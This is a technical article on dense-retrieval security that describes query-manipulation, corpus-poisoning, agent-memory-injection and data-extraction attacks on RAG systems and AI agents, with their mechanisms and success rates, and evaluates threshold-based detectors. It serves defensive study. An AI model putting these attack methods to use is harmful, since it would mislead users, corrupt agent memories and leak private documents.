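# Defending Dense Retrieval Against Manipulated Queries

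## How dense retrieval ranks documents and how a detector's errors are counted

Dense retrieval searches a collection of documents by meaning. A neural network, the encoder, turns each document and the searcher's query into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The system returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. The vector that an encoder assigns to a text or an image is called its embedding. Search engines use dense retrieval, as do the long-term memories of AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model receives the retrieved passages with the question and bases its answer on them.

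*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, traces the comparison of queries and documents as vectors to the vector space model that Gerard Salton and colleagues published in 1975. In that model, each coordinate of a vector held the weight of one word, so a query and a document could match only if they shared words. Dense retrieval still compares vectors but learns them from data, so a search for "car insurance" can find a page about motor policies.

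The ranking depends on the position of the query's vector, so anyone who can shift that vector can change which documents the system retrieves. A manipulated query is one that its author, or someone between the author and the search system, has altered so that retrieval returns what an attacker wants. Often the attacker has also added their own document, called a planted passage, to the collection for the altered query to retrieve.

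### From text to a ranked list

A dense retriever has a query encoder and a document encoder, and in many systems one network does both jobs. Engineers usually train it on pairs of matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that matching texts get similar vectors and mismatched texts do not. The system computes the document vectors in advance and stores them in an index, so it only needs to encode the query at search time. BGE-M3, the retriever in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, while some newer retrievers built on large language models produce vectors of 4,096.

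Two formulas do the comparing. The inner product of a query vector q and a document vector d multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The cosine divides that by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Many systems normalise their embeddings, dividing each vector by its length so that it lies on a sphere of radius 1. The inner product then equals the cosine. The squared distance between a query embedding q and a document embedding d is 2 − 2cos(q, d), so the document nearest the query has the highest cosine.

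The retrieval similarity of a document is its cosine (or inner product) with the query. The system sorts documents by this similarity and returns the top-k, the k documents with the highest values, where k is commonly 5, 10 or 20. Any other document must exceed the k-th highest similarity to enter the top-k. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) puts this value at about 0.68 for k = 10 in a collection of 100,000 documents. The value is specific to each query and changes when the query moves.

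This can happen even in three dimensions. In this example, a system ranks four documents against the query vector (0.80, 0.48, 0.36) and returns two results. All the vectors have length 1. The query then changes slightly, to (0.80, 0.36, 0.48).

| Document | Vector | Cosine with original query | Cosine with changed query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.864 | 0.768 |
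| C | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.768 | 0.864 |
| D | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.576 | 0.600 |

The original query returns B and A, while the changed one returns C and A because B has fallen from first place to third. Yet the cosine similarity between the two query vectors is 0.986, which is an angle of about ten degrees.

If the query moves by a distance δ, the gap between two documents' scores changes by at most δ times the distance between those documents. Here the query moved 0.170 and B and C are 1.131 apart, so the gap could change by at most 0.192. It changed by exactly that much, from 0.096 in B's favour to 0.096 in C's, because the query moved parallel to the line from B to C. A move of the same size in another direction would have changed the gap less, perhaps not at all.

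### Geometry that helps an attacker

Vector length is the simplest case. Suppose the system ranks by raw inner product and someone doubles document D's vector to (0, 1.2, 1.6). Its direction and its cosine with the original query, 0.576, stay the same, but its inner product rises from 0.576 to 1.152, which puts the worst match of the four in first place. Cosine ranking prevents this. It is also justified even when no one is manipulating vectors because, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), length may reflect things unrelated to meaning, such as word frequency.

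Some dense retrievers rank by cosine and others by inner product, according to *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026). The choice seems to matter for security. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked eight retrievers, with full access to each, by planting ten optimised passages in collections of millions. Against Contriever, the only one of the eight to use the inner product, at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for 49% to 94% of test queries, depending on the collection, while the highest figure for any other retriever was 23%. But inner-product ranking can't be the whole explanation, because DPR also uses it and a version of DPR resisted a similar attack. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that ten passages succeeded on only 3.8% of questions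 against that version, compared with 98.1% against a version of Contriever.

Embeddings also fill the sphere unevenly, a property called anisotropy. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) showed in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that the embeddings of several popular retrievers cluster in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have cosines far above the roughly 1/√768, or 0.04, typical of two random directions in 768 dimensions. For a defender, this means a cosine of 0.7 may be unusual in one retriever and ordinary in another.

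The crowded retrievers were also easier to attack in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered queries. Across seven cosine retrievers searching MS MARCO, a large set of web passages, the average cosine between random documents correlated at 0.97 with the loss of accuracy when synonyms replaced words in the query. For planted passages, the correlation was 0.91. Seven retrievers is a small sample, and training a model to spread its vectors more evenly did not consistently make it more robust. Crowding seems to be a warning sign of vulnerability, but these results don't establish it as a cause.

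Hubs are documents that appear among the nearest neighbours of a great many queries. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of other points. In high dimensions, these counts become very lopsided. *HypRAG* (2026) reports an extreme case, from running 6,980 queries with k = 10 over 100,000 passages. The queries returned 69,800 results in total, so about 30% of the passages would have gone unretrieved even if no passage appeared twice. With one way of building the embeddings, 97.45% went unretrieved, and the remaining 2,550 or so passages appeared an average of 27 times each.

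Hubs tend to sit near the centre of the collection, and the four documents above show why. Their average is (0.55, 0.35, 0.40), which has length 0.765. Scaling it to length 1 gives a vector H. The original query's average cosine with the four documents is 0.752, and dividing that by 0.765 gives its cosine with H, 0.983. H ranks above all four documents for this query and for the changed query, where its cosine is 0.991. H is also closer to each of A, B, C and D than any of the other three documents is.

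The division holds for any collection of unit vectors, so a document at the centre scores at least as high as the average document whenever the average score is positive. To rank first, it must also beat the best document. This is easier in high dimensions because the cosines concentrate around their average and few are far above it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on real embeddings in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. The centre of the whole collection lost its advantage as the collection grew, but the centres of clusters of about 100 vectors kept theirs. Under cosine similarity, these cluster centres were the nearest neighbour in more than 74% of cases at every collection size up to 100,000. Almost no genuine documents lie in these central regions, so a document planted there has little competition.

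Natural hubs make search results worse, and deliberately constructed hubs can be far stronger. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) cites a text-to-image search experiment in which a single constructed hub ranked first for 84% of test queries.

### Where a defence can act

The earliest time to check a document is when it enters the collection. This check runs once per document and can keep a bad one out altogether. It can use the document's text and embedding, and perhaps a sample of past queries. For example, *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) compares each new entry in an agent's memory with recent queries before storing it. No check at this stage can use the query that will later retrieve the document.

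Pathak and Sharma planted small groups of documents around a single target query, each unremarkable on its own, and compared them with genuine uploads on a narrow topic. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best classifier working at storage time caught 4.2% of the attacks. A detector that also used users' queries caught all of them. This result applies to coordinated groups of this kind; a single broad hub is much easier to detect at storage time.

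The defender's second opportunity comes when the query arrives, before any results are retrieved. The defender has the query's text and vector and can refuse the query, clean it or rewrite it. Rewriting may remove a trigger, which is a word, symbol or phrase that makes the attacker's document rank high when it appears in a query. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, warns that rewriting often fails because a good semantic retriever gives a paraphrase nearly the same vector as the original, so the planted passage is still retrieved. This stage still has an advantage against manipulated queries because it is the first at which the altered text exists.

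After retrieval, the defender has the query, the k documents and all their scores, and can compare the documents with one another before a language model reads them. Most published filters for RAG work at this stage, but they delay every search. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, timed several on a desktop processor. Looking for near-duplicates took 0.4 milliseconds per query, while testing the retrieved passages for contradictions took 7.3 seconds. Methods that rely on a majority vote among the retrieved passages also need the bad ones to be a minority, which they were not when Pathak and Sharma's ten documents took all ten places.

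### Counting a detector's errors

A detector scores each item, which may be a query or a stored passage, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. An error rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts queries or passages.

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags. If it flags 18 of 20 manipulated queries, the rate is 90% and the miss rate is 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. If it flags 10 of 1,000, the rate is 1%. Because attacks are usually rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If the same detector screens 100,000 ordinary queries and 20 manipulated ones, it raises 1,000 false alarms and 18 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

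Both rates depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose three attacks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign items score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The attack scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector catches two of the three attacks and wrongly flags one of the four benign items.

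Halving every score leaves the order and the AUROC of 0.75 unchanged, but the detector then catches nothing at the threshold of 0.6. Something close to this happened in Kumar and Sahaym's experiments. When they padded planted medical passages with shuffled filler words, the AUROC of their own detector stayed at 0.953, but the detector missed 98.6% of the passages at the threshold in use. Moving the threshold to allow 5% false positives reduced the misses to 32.1%.

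Unlike these figures, retrieval attack success measures whether the attack worked. It is the share of targeted queries whose top-k results contain at least one of the attacker's documents. If an attacker targets 50 queries and a planted passage appears in the results for 30, the success rate is 60%. A larger k makes success easier, so top-20 and top-5 figures are not comparable.

The choice of test queries can matter even more, because a working attack can look weak if the evaluation leaves out the query manipulation. Gowda re-ran AgentPoison, an attack that pairs planted memory entries with a trigger, and measured 25% success on plain queries. When the queries included the trigger, as the attack's designers had specified, success rose to 100%, and the typical cosine similarity between query and planted entry rose from about 0.45 to about 0.78.

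A high true-positive rate doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate. If an attacker plants ten passages for the same query and a filter removes nine, the filter has a true-positive rate of 90%. But if the tenth passage is still in the top-k, the attack succeeds for that query.

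## How queries are manipulated and what each attack changes

A defence can work only if it examines something the attack changes. Some attackers control only the query, some can also add documents to the collection, and some ask many questions and keep the answers. Some want the system to retrieve a particular document, while others want to copy documents they have no right to see.

Most published attacks do not alter the query. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by the point at which the attacker first acts. The attacker plants content in the collection in 42 of them and extracts or infers private documents in 16. Only five papers describe attacks on retrieval itself. Two of those attacks tamper with the retriever, and the other three, GGPP, Medusa and RAG-Pull, alter the query. This count understates the importance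 of altered queries, because it lists AgentPoison and EmoRAG under planting, although both also need a trigger in the query.

### Redirecting a query to a chosen document

Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP) adds a few tokens (words or pieces of words) to the start of a question. In *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose tokens that would make the system retrieve a wrong passage and fail to retrieve the right one. The wrong passage was already in the collection, not planted by the attacker, so checking the stored passages would not reveal the attack.

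Write q′ for the embedding of the changed question, w for that of the wrong passage and r for that of the right one. In one version of the attack, the attacker looks for tokens that make this quantity small:

1 − cos(w, q′) + λ cos(r, q′)

The first part shrinks as the query approaches the wrong passage, the second shrinks as it moves away from the right one, and λ sets the balance between them. Only the query's embedding moves. The attacker needs full access to the encoder and must know both passages, but doesn't need to know the rest of the collection.

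The change is discrete because the attacker can only swap one token for another, but a short prefix can still move the embedding a long way. Three of the four encoders in the tests average the token vectors, so five tokens in front of a ten-token question contribute a third of the vectors in the average. They also change the other ten vectors, because each token's vector in these models depends on the tokens before it.

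Adding five tokens to a question brought the wrong passage into the top ten for 60% to 89% of questions with GPT-J-6B as the encoder, depending on the dataset, compared with 30% to 59% for Mistral-7B and 46% to 65% for Qwen-7B. But these are general language models, and each dataset had only 1,000 entries. Before any attack, GPT-J-6B put the right passage in the top ten for only 51.5% of questions about film and television actors, and Hu and colleagues excluded the questions it failed from the test. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is a better guide to a working system because it was trained for retrieval. It found the right passage for at least 96.9% of questions in every dataset, yet adding ten tokens brought the wrong one into the top ten for 20% to 72%.

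Keeping the encoder's identity secret gives limited protection. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) shows that an outsider can infer which encoder a search system uses if they have the system's documents and a list of candidate encoders. Many systems search public documents with public encoders, so both conditions are realistic.

Images allow much finer changes than text. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks medical systems that take a chest X-ray, retrieve written reports that match it and give them to a model that writes a new report. The attack leaves the stored reports unchanged and alters the pixels of healthy X-rays so that their embeddings move towards reports of disease and away from normal ones. The attacker could be the person who submits the image, perhaps to fake evidence of a misdiagnosis and claim money from a hospital.

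A fixed budget of 2 to 32 steps on a scale of 255 limited how far any pixel could change. The perturbation is continuous, apart from rounding when a computer stores the image. This matters to a defender because some proofs about detectors, including Gowda's, apply only to continuous changes.

Shang and colleagues assumed no access to the target retriever. They computed the pixel changes on other image-and-text models and relied on the effect carrying over. How well it did so varied greatly between retrievers. These are the success rates for false pneumonia reports when LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, wrote the report:

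| Largest pixel change | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98% | 14% | 48% |
| 8/255 | 98% | 63% | 66% |
| 32/255 | 99% | 87% | 93% |

Shang and colleagues report an average success rate above 90% under suitable settings. The bottom row averages 93%, but at the same pixel budget the average is only 82% to 83% when a general-purpose model writes the report or when the false diagnosis is edema. The PMC-CLIP column provides little information about Medusa, because two older attacks also succeeded at least 95% of the time against that retriever at the smallest budget. The attack was also easier because half of the 2,000 reports in the pneumonia collection described pneumonia, so the image only had to move towards a large group of documents. The success rate measures false final reports, so it isn't directly comparable with GGPP's retrieval figures.

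*RAG-Pull* (2025) describes an attack on code search that inserts invisible Unicode characters into both a query and a code snippet in a public repository. The encoder processes these characters, which shifts both embeddings and leads the system to retrieve the attacker's snippet. That snippet may contain a serious security flaw. The attacker needs a way to alter both queries and code, but the person searching may have unknowingly copied the altered query from a website that offers ready-made prompts. The change to the text is discrete because each hidden character is either present or absent.

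### Triggers that retrieve planted passages

A trigger lets an attacker prepare one change that works on many different queries. AgentPoison, an attack on the memories and knowledge bases of AI agents, searches for a trigger phrase. According to *AgentPoison* (2024), queries containing the phrase land in a unique and compact region of the embedding space, and the attacker doesn't have to train any model. Ben-Tov and Sharif add that the attack steers the planted passages into the same region, which is otherwise empty. The planted passages therefore face little competition from genuine entries.

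Both the query and the planted entry contain the trigger phrase, a discrete change that shifts both embeddings. The attacker needs an encoder to optimise the phrase on and write access to the memory. They also need a way to insert the phrase into the victim's query, such as control of the interface where the victim types.

Without the trigger, a query stays among genuine entries on its own subject. This explains why the attack in Gowda's results succeeded 25% of the time on plain queries and 100% of the time on triggered ones.

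Gowda added five planted entries to a memory of 1,000 harmless synthetic ones and used a small encoder called MiniLM. Enlarging the memory, which makes more genuine entries compete for each place, weakened two attacks that use no trigger. At 1,000 entries, MINJA's success fell to 14% and InjecMEM's to 7%, but AgentPoison's did not fall. However, AgentPoison depends on the stored text surviving intact. Gowda measured no successful retrievals in Mem0, a memory product in which a language model rewrites entries before storing them.

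An emoticon, a face made of punctuation and other symbols, can act as a trigger without any optimisation. *EmoRAG* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) put the same emoticon in the query and in five texts planted in a collection of millions. The attacker has to add those texts but needs no access to the retriever's internals. With the Contriever retriever, a single emoticon at the start of the query gave an F1 score above 0.92 on all three datasets, two of general questions and one of code.

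F1 here combines the share of returned texts that the attacker planted with the share of planted texts that the system returned. These shares are equal when the system returns five texts and the attacker has planted five, so an F1 of 0.92 means that planted texts filled 4.6 of the five places on average. Without the emoticon, F1 was zero.

Zhou and colleagues tested pairings of seven emoticons and found that the retriever returned a planted text only when the query contained the same emoticon as the text. About 83% of the 96 emoticons they tried worked almost perfectly as triggers. Emoji, the small pictures that many models have in their vocabularies, were much less effective.

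Emoticons seem to have this effect because they are rare in the retrievers' training data. Zhou and colleagues argue that the vectors for rare tokens lie far from those of common words but close to one another. Their plots show ordinary queries spread widely and queries with emoticons in a tight cluster. An emoticon at the end of the query had little effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest that position matters because an emoticon at the start changes the position number of every later word. That could explain the result for Contriever, the only retriever in the position test. It fits less well with retrievers built on Mistral or Qwen2, which encode the distances between words, because a prefix leaves those distances unchanged.

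The four retrievers with more than seven billion parameters failed more often than the smaller ones, with F1 scores of 1.00 on every dataset compared with 0.96 to 0.99. The gap is at most 0.04, with all scores near the maximum, and the large models also differ in design and training, so size may not be the cause. Li and colleagues found the opposite within a single model family, Qwen3, where larger models were generally more robust to the changes they tested.

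The emoticon can come from an innocent user who pastes text from social media, or from an attacker who queries the system directly, for instance to make a code-review tool approve unsafe code. Warning users about strange symbols would not help in the second case, because the attacker controls the whole query.

### Queries that copy out a private collection

An attacker stealing a collection wants each query to retrieve something new, whatever the document. Cohen and colleagues introduced the Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA) for this purpose in 2024. *SNAPRAG* (2026) explains that DGEA picks a target vector unlike anything already taken, then assembles text whose embedding lies near that target. The query also includes an instruction for the language model to repeat what the system retrieved. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) notes that DGEA keeps this instruction from moving the query's embedding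 away from the target.

In each round, the attacker makes discrete edits to the query's text, which move its embedding to a new position. The attacker adds no documents to the corpus, so the document embeddings don't change. The attack requires access to the system's encoder and its answers.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared DGEA with five other extraction methods on medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon articles. Each method's score was the number of different documents retrieved divided by the total number of results, so repeats lowered it. DGEA averaged 60.9%, while IKEA and CopyBreak, which send natural-sounding queries, scored 24.5% and 26.5%.

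The share of the collection that the attacker took also depends on how many queries they sent, so DGEA's score of 60.9% doesn't mean that they took 60.9% of it. DGEA's careful choice of targets seems to contribute little, since a simpler method that aimed each query at the embedding of a random piece of ordinary text scored 56.9%.

DGEA's queries are not natural language, which lowers their similarity to the documents they retrieve. On the medical collection, this similarity was mostly near 0.2, compared with about 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak. Requiring a minimum similarity reduced DGEA's average across the four collections to 24.0%. The attack also did much worse when the attacker's encoder differed from the system's. Inferring the right encoder would be harder for DGEA than for GGPP, because the published method for doing so needs the documents, which the DGEA attacker lacks.

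How much text leaks depends heavily on the language model. In *LeakDojo* (2026), the attack from *Pirates of the RAG* scored 88.3% for leakage of company emails with Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. The gap came mainly from whether the model repeated the retrieved text, not from what the retriever found. A low leakage figure may therefore be weak evidence about the retriever, and replacing the language model could remove the protection.

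### Honest typos and rewordings

People constantly change queries without meaning any harm, and these changes can still make retrieval worse. Li and colleagues measured the loss in nDCG@10, which scores how well a retriever ranks relevant documents in its first ten results. On MS MARCO, a typo in one word lowered Contriever's score by about 42%. Qwen3, Linq and GTE, three general-purpose retrievers built on large language models, lost only 6% to 12%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which are also built on language models but designed for queries that require reasoning, lost about 27%, so a language-model backbone doesn't guarantee resistance to typos.

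Changing a query's wording reduced every retriever's performance. On MS MARCO, replacing one word with a synonym reduced it by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing the query reduced it by 13% to 20%. Removing words such as "the" and "of" reduced it by 3% to 10%. Short queries probably explain part of the drop. MS MARCO queries average six words, so replacing one word changes much of the query. On HotpotQA, where queries average 17.6 words, paraphrasing reduced performance by only about 3%.

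The synonym figures may overstate the effect of rewording by ordinary users, because a program chose the replacements. It replaced "come out" with "arriving out", for example, which few people would type. Even with some allowance for this, ordinary variation can lower accuracy by a fifth or more, so a drop in accuracy alone is not enough to identify an attack.

The direction in which a query moves is a better guide to whether it was attacked than how unusual it looks. A typo may move the query away from the right document, but not towards any particular one. GGPP moves the query towards a document chosen in advance, and a trigger moves many unrelated queries to the same place. A detector that measures only how unusual a query looks may flag misspelled queries along with attacks, unless its designers include misspellings among the benign examples.

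Some attacks plant passages without changing the query. In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), the attacker planted one item for each of 85 expected programming tasks. Paraphrasing the queries reduced their average similarity to the planted items from 0.772 to 0.724, but all 85 items stayed in the top three results. Because the queries in such an attack are not manipulated, only a check on the stored or retrieved items can catch it.

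### The signal each attack leaves

A filter that flags unusually high similarity could catch a triggered query but miss DGEA, whose similarities are unusually low. Researchers have measured the signals listed below for AgentPoison, EmoRAG and DGEA. Those for GGPP, Medusa and RAG-Pull follow from how the attacks work, and a defender would still have to test whether they are strong enough to use.

| Change to the query | What the attacker must control | Signal in the query or its results | Signal in the collection |
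|---|---|---|---|
| Added tokens (GGPP) | The query | Out-of-place words at the start; top result doesn't fit the readable question | None |
| Altered pixels (Medusa) | The image | Retrieved reports contradict what the image shows | None |
| Invisible characters (RAG-Pull) | The query and a code snippet | Hidden characters | The same kind of characters in the snippet |
| Optimised trigger (AgentPoison) | The query and some memory entries | Similarity to a planted entry rises from about 0.45 to 0.78; unrelated queries land close together | A few entries in an otherwise empty region |
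| Emoticon (EmoRAG) | Planted texts, plus a query that contains the emoticon | Queries cluster tightly; results share a rare symbol but not the subject | The same emoticon in several texts |
| Sweeping queries (DGEA) | A long series of queries | Unnatural text; similarity near 0.2; few repeated results | None |
| Honest typo or rewording | Nothing | Less accurate results, with no common destination | None |

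## Setting a threshold on similarity scores

A score filter flags an item when a similarity score crosses a threshold. It adds little computation, because a dense retriever already computes similarities to rank its documents. The defender has to decide which scores to use, whether low or high ones are suspicious, and where to put the threshold.

Whether the threshold is a minimum or a maximum depends on the attack. A filter against DGEA sets a minimum similarity, because the attack's extraction queries are poor matches for the documents they retrieve. Planted passages match their target queries unusually well, so filtering them out requires a maximum.

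### A minimum for extraction queries

The system retrieves the top-k documents, then discards any whose cosine similarity with the query is below a threshold. Qi and colleagues tested thresholds from −1, which removes nothing, to 0.7. Thresholds up to 0 had no effect because almost all the similarities were positive. A threshold of 0.3 clearly reduced extraction by DGEA and by three simpler attacks that use random words, sentences or target vectors. It had less effect on IKEA and CopyBreak, whose natural-sounding queries mostly score above 0.3.

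Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 reduced the success of nearly every attack to close to zero. But recall, the share of relevant documents that the system finds, fell steeply between 0.3 and 0.7. The cut-offs that stop natural-sounding extraction queries therefore also prevent honest users from getting some relevant documents.

In Qi and colleagues' main comparison, the filter reduced CopyBreak's average score only from 26.5% to 22.4%, and IKEA's score rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. Repeated documents lower the score, so it can rise when the filter removes them, even if IKEA's attacker obtains no more documents.

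Attackers can also adapt. When Qi and colleagues made each new query differ from the previous ones, DGEA's score against the filter rose from 24.0% to 30.4%. The filter worked similarly in other languages, cutting DGEA's score from 51.0% to 29.0% on Chinese medical text and from 39.5% to 19.5% on Vietnamese. IKEA's score fell by only about two points on each.

A cut-off that suits one encoder can be useless or ruinous in another. *Embedding Inference Attack* reports recall among the first 1,000 results on MS MARCO:

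| Encoder | No cut-off | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-v2 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| GTR-T5-base | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 76.9% |
| MiniLM-L6 | 96.5% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 39.4% |
| LaBSE | 54.2% | 14.6% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

E5-large-v2 lost nothing because the filter removed almost no documents. Even at a cut-off of 0.75, it kept an average of 998.6 of the 1,000. With LaBSE, a cut-off of 0.60 left one document per query.

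The MiniLM row overstates the harm to a system that returns only a few documents. Mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first relevant document is nearer the top, fell only from 0.305 to 0.300 at a cut-off of 0.60, but it fell to 0.209 at 0.75.

In the same experiments, the attacker tried to identify the system's encoder from the documents it returned. A minimum similarity score of 0.50 stopped all 33 odd queries (random strings, bare instructions and questions about the system itself), but 580 ordinary questions still worked, down from 1,249 with no minimum.

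### A maximum for queries aimed at one document

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a document and wants to know whether a private collection contains it. This could reveal, for example, that someone is a patient at a particular clinic. The attacker builds a query from the document's text, so if the collection contains the document, the query matches it far better than any other document.

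Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a filter for such queries called Mirabel. It examines the query, and it calculates a new threshold for each one. Mirabel compares the query with all n documents, sets aside the highest similarity, and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. The threshold is:

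τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ/√(2 ln n)

The first two terms estimate the highest score that n documents would produce by chance if their similarities followed a bell curve. The third term adds a margin, with c = 2.97 for a target false-positive rate of 5%. If μ is 0.35 and σ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.576 for 1,000 documents and 0.641 for a million, because a larger collection tends to produce a higher top score by chance.

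When a query exceeds its threshold, Mirabel hides the best-matching document and lets the system answer from the others. The attacker then gets much the same answer whether or not the collection contains the document.

Half the queries in Choi and colleagues' detection test targeted documents in the collection. Mirabel caught at least 93% of these when the attacker used half of the document or a copy with some words masked. Against an attack that asks natural questions about the document, it classified 72% to 83% of queries correctly. GPT-4o, given only the query's text, did no better than chance on that attack.

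False positives far exceeded the 5% target in some tests. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, Mirabel caught every half-document query but classified only 84.4% of all queries correctly, which implies that it flagged about 31% of the other queries. The bell-curve assumption may be the cause, because an ordinary query often has a few relevant documents that score higher than expected by chance.

The false alarms did little damage because the user lost only one document each time. With five retrieved documents, the share of correct answers fell from 27.2% to 25.3% on one set of 200 general-knowledge questions and from 73.0% to 70.0% on another. A filter that refused every flagged query would have done much more harm at the same threshold.

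### The cost of a maximum on passages

Relevant passages also match the query well, so capping similarity scores can remove documents that users need. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) shows this with a filter that doesn't compare embeddings but rejects any document containing too large a share of the query's words.

A limit of 95% stopped planted documents that repeated the whole query. On clean data, it only reduced the ranking score nDCG from 0.465 to 0.440 for SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts. It halved the score for NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134, probably because the queries there are short and many genuine documents contain every query word.

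The filter did much worse when the planted documents repeated only four of the query's terms. At the 95% limit, these documents still had an exposure rate of 78.0% on SciFact and 22.3% on NFCorpus. Lowering the limit to 40% cut the rates to 5.3% and 0.3%, but nDCG on clean data fell below 0.09 on both collections.

Some filters have no good threshold. TrustRAG compares retrieved passages with one another and removes those that are too alike. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested ten TrustRAG thresholds between 0.10 and 0.99 on a question-answering test called NeoQA. With no defence and no attack, the system answered 29.13% of questions correctly. With TrustRAG, the best result was 12.62%, at a threshold of 0.99. At that threshold, the filter still removed 64% of the passages when there was no attack, and the *CamoDocs* attack succeeded 25% of the time.

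### Planting memories without write access

Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, sets a maximum similarity score for new entries in an AI agent's memory. Gowda tested it against AgentPoison and against MINJA and InjecMEM, two attacks that need neither a trigger nor permission to edit the memory.

MINJA, described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), exploits agents that save their past work and retrieve similar cases as examples. In one example, an attacker wants a medical agent to confuse one patient's records with another's. The attacker adds misleading text to ordinary queries, which leads the agent to write and save false reasoning that links the two patients. The attacker then gradually shortens the added text until the saved query looks like one any user might send. When someone else later asks about the first patient, the agent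 retrieves the false record and follows its reasoning.

The attack doesn't alter the victim's query, but it requires users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues tested agents for web shopping, medical records and general questions. On average, the attacker succeeded in storing malicious records 98.2% of the time and in producing the intended false reasoning 76.8% of the time.

*InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent. The attacker plants text that combines an optimised command with a topical anchor, which is wording that makes the system retrieve the planted text for queries on a chosen subject.

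Gowda measured 14% retrieval success for MINJA, which isn't comparable with the 98.2% because that figure is for records stored, not retrieved. Retrieval also depends on what else is in the memory. When Gowda included Wikipedia passages in the memory and asked factual questions, MINJA's retrieval success rose to 58%, while InjecMEM's fell to zero because its entries covered the wrong subjects.

*SMSR* (2026) cites separate work that also found that legitimate memories dilute such attacks. In Gowda's tests, MINJA's success rate was 65% with 100 entries, 60% with 500 and 14% with 1,000. The sudden drop suggests that something other than the number of entries changed between the last two tests, so these figures don't show how quickly dilution happens.

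Even a 14% success rate is serious over time. If each query independently has a 14% chance of retrieving a planted entry, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 20 queries will do so.

### How MEMSAD scores a new entry

MEMSAD checks an entry before the agent stores it:

1. It keeps a rolling history of recent queries, in which each new query replaces the oldest once the history is full.
2. It computes the cosine between the candidate entry c and every query q in the history.
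3. It finds the highest of these values, max cos(c, q).
4. It averages that maximum with the mean of all the values, which gives the entry's score.
5. It rejects the entry if the score exceeds μ + κσ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of entries the defender believes are benign. The defender chooses κ, the number of standard deviations the threshold lies above μ.

A high maximum similarity score identifies an entry that closely matches one query, while a high mean identifies one that resembles many. Gowda's main theorem, which links evasion to a loss of retrieval rank, applies exactly to the maximum alone. Extending the theorem to the average requires a further assumption, but Gowda uses the average because it better detects entries that target many queries.

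Suppose benign entries have a mean score of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and κ is 2. The threshold is 0.40 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.48. The table shows how MEMSAD would treat two new entries with a history of four queries:

| | Cosines with the four past queries | Maximum | Mean | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | 0.72, 0.35, 0.28, 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.56 | Reject |
| Entry 2 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.26, 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.41 | Store |

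In a longer history, one close match hardly changes the mean. If the mean is 0.25, an entry's maximum must exceed 0.71 for its score to pass 0.48. An attacker who targets a single query can therefore reach a fairly high similarity without being flagged. A genuine memory that closely matches a common question could also exceed the threshold, since the score doesn't measure whether the text is true or harmful.

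The check is fast. With a history of 20 queries, Gowda measured 0.8 milliseconds per entry on a laptop-class processor.

### How many benign samples the threshold needs

A defender only has estimates of μ and σ, so the calculated threshold will differ somewhat from the one that unlimited benign data would give. Gowda's bound on this difference, for N benign samples, is:

σ × (1/√N + κ/√(2(N − 1))) × √(2 ln(4/δ))

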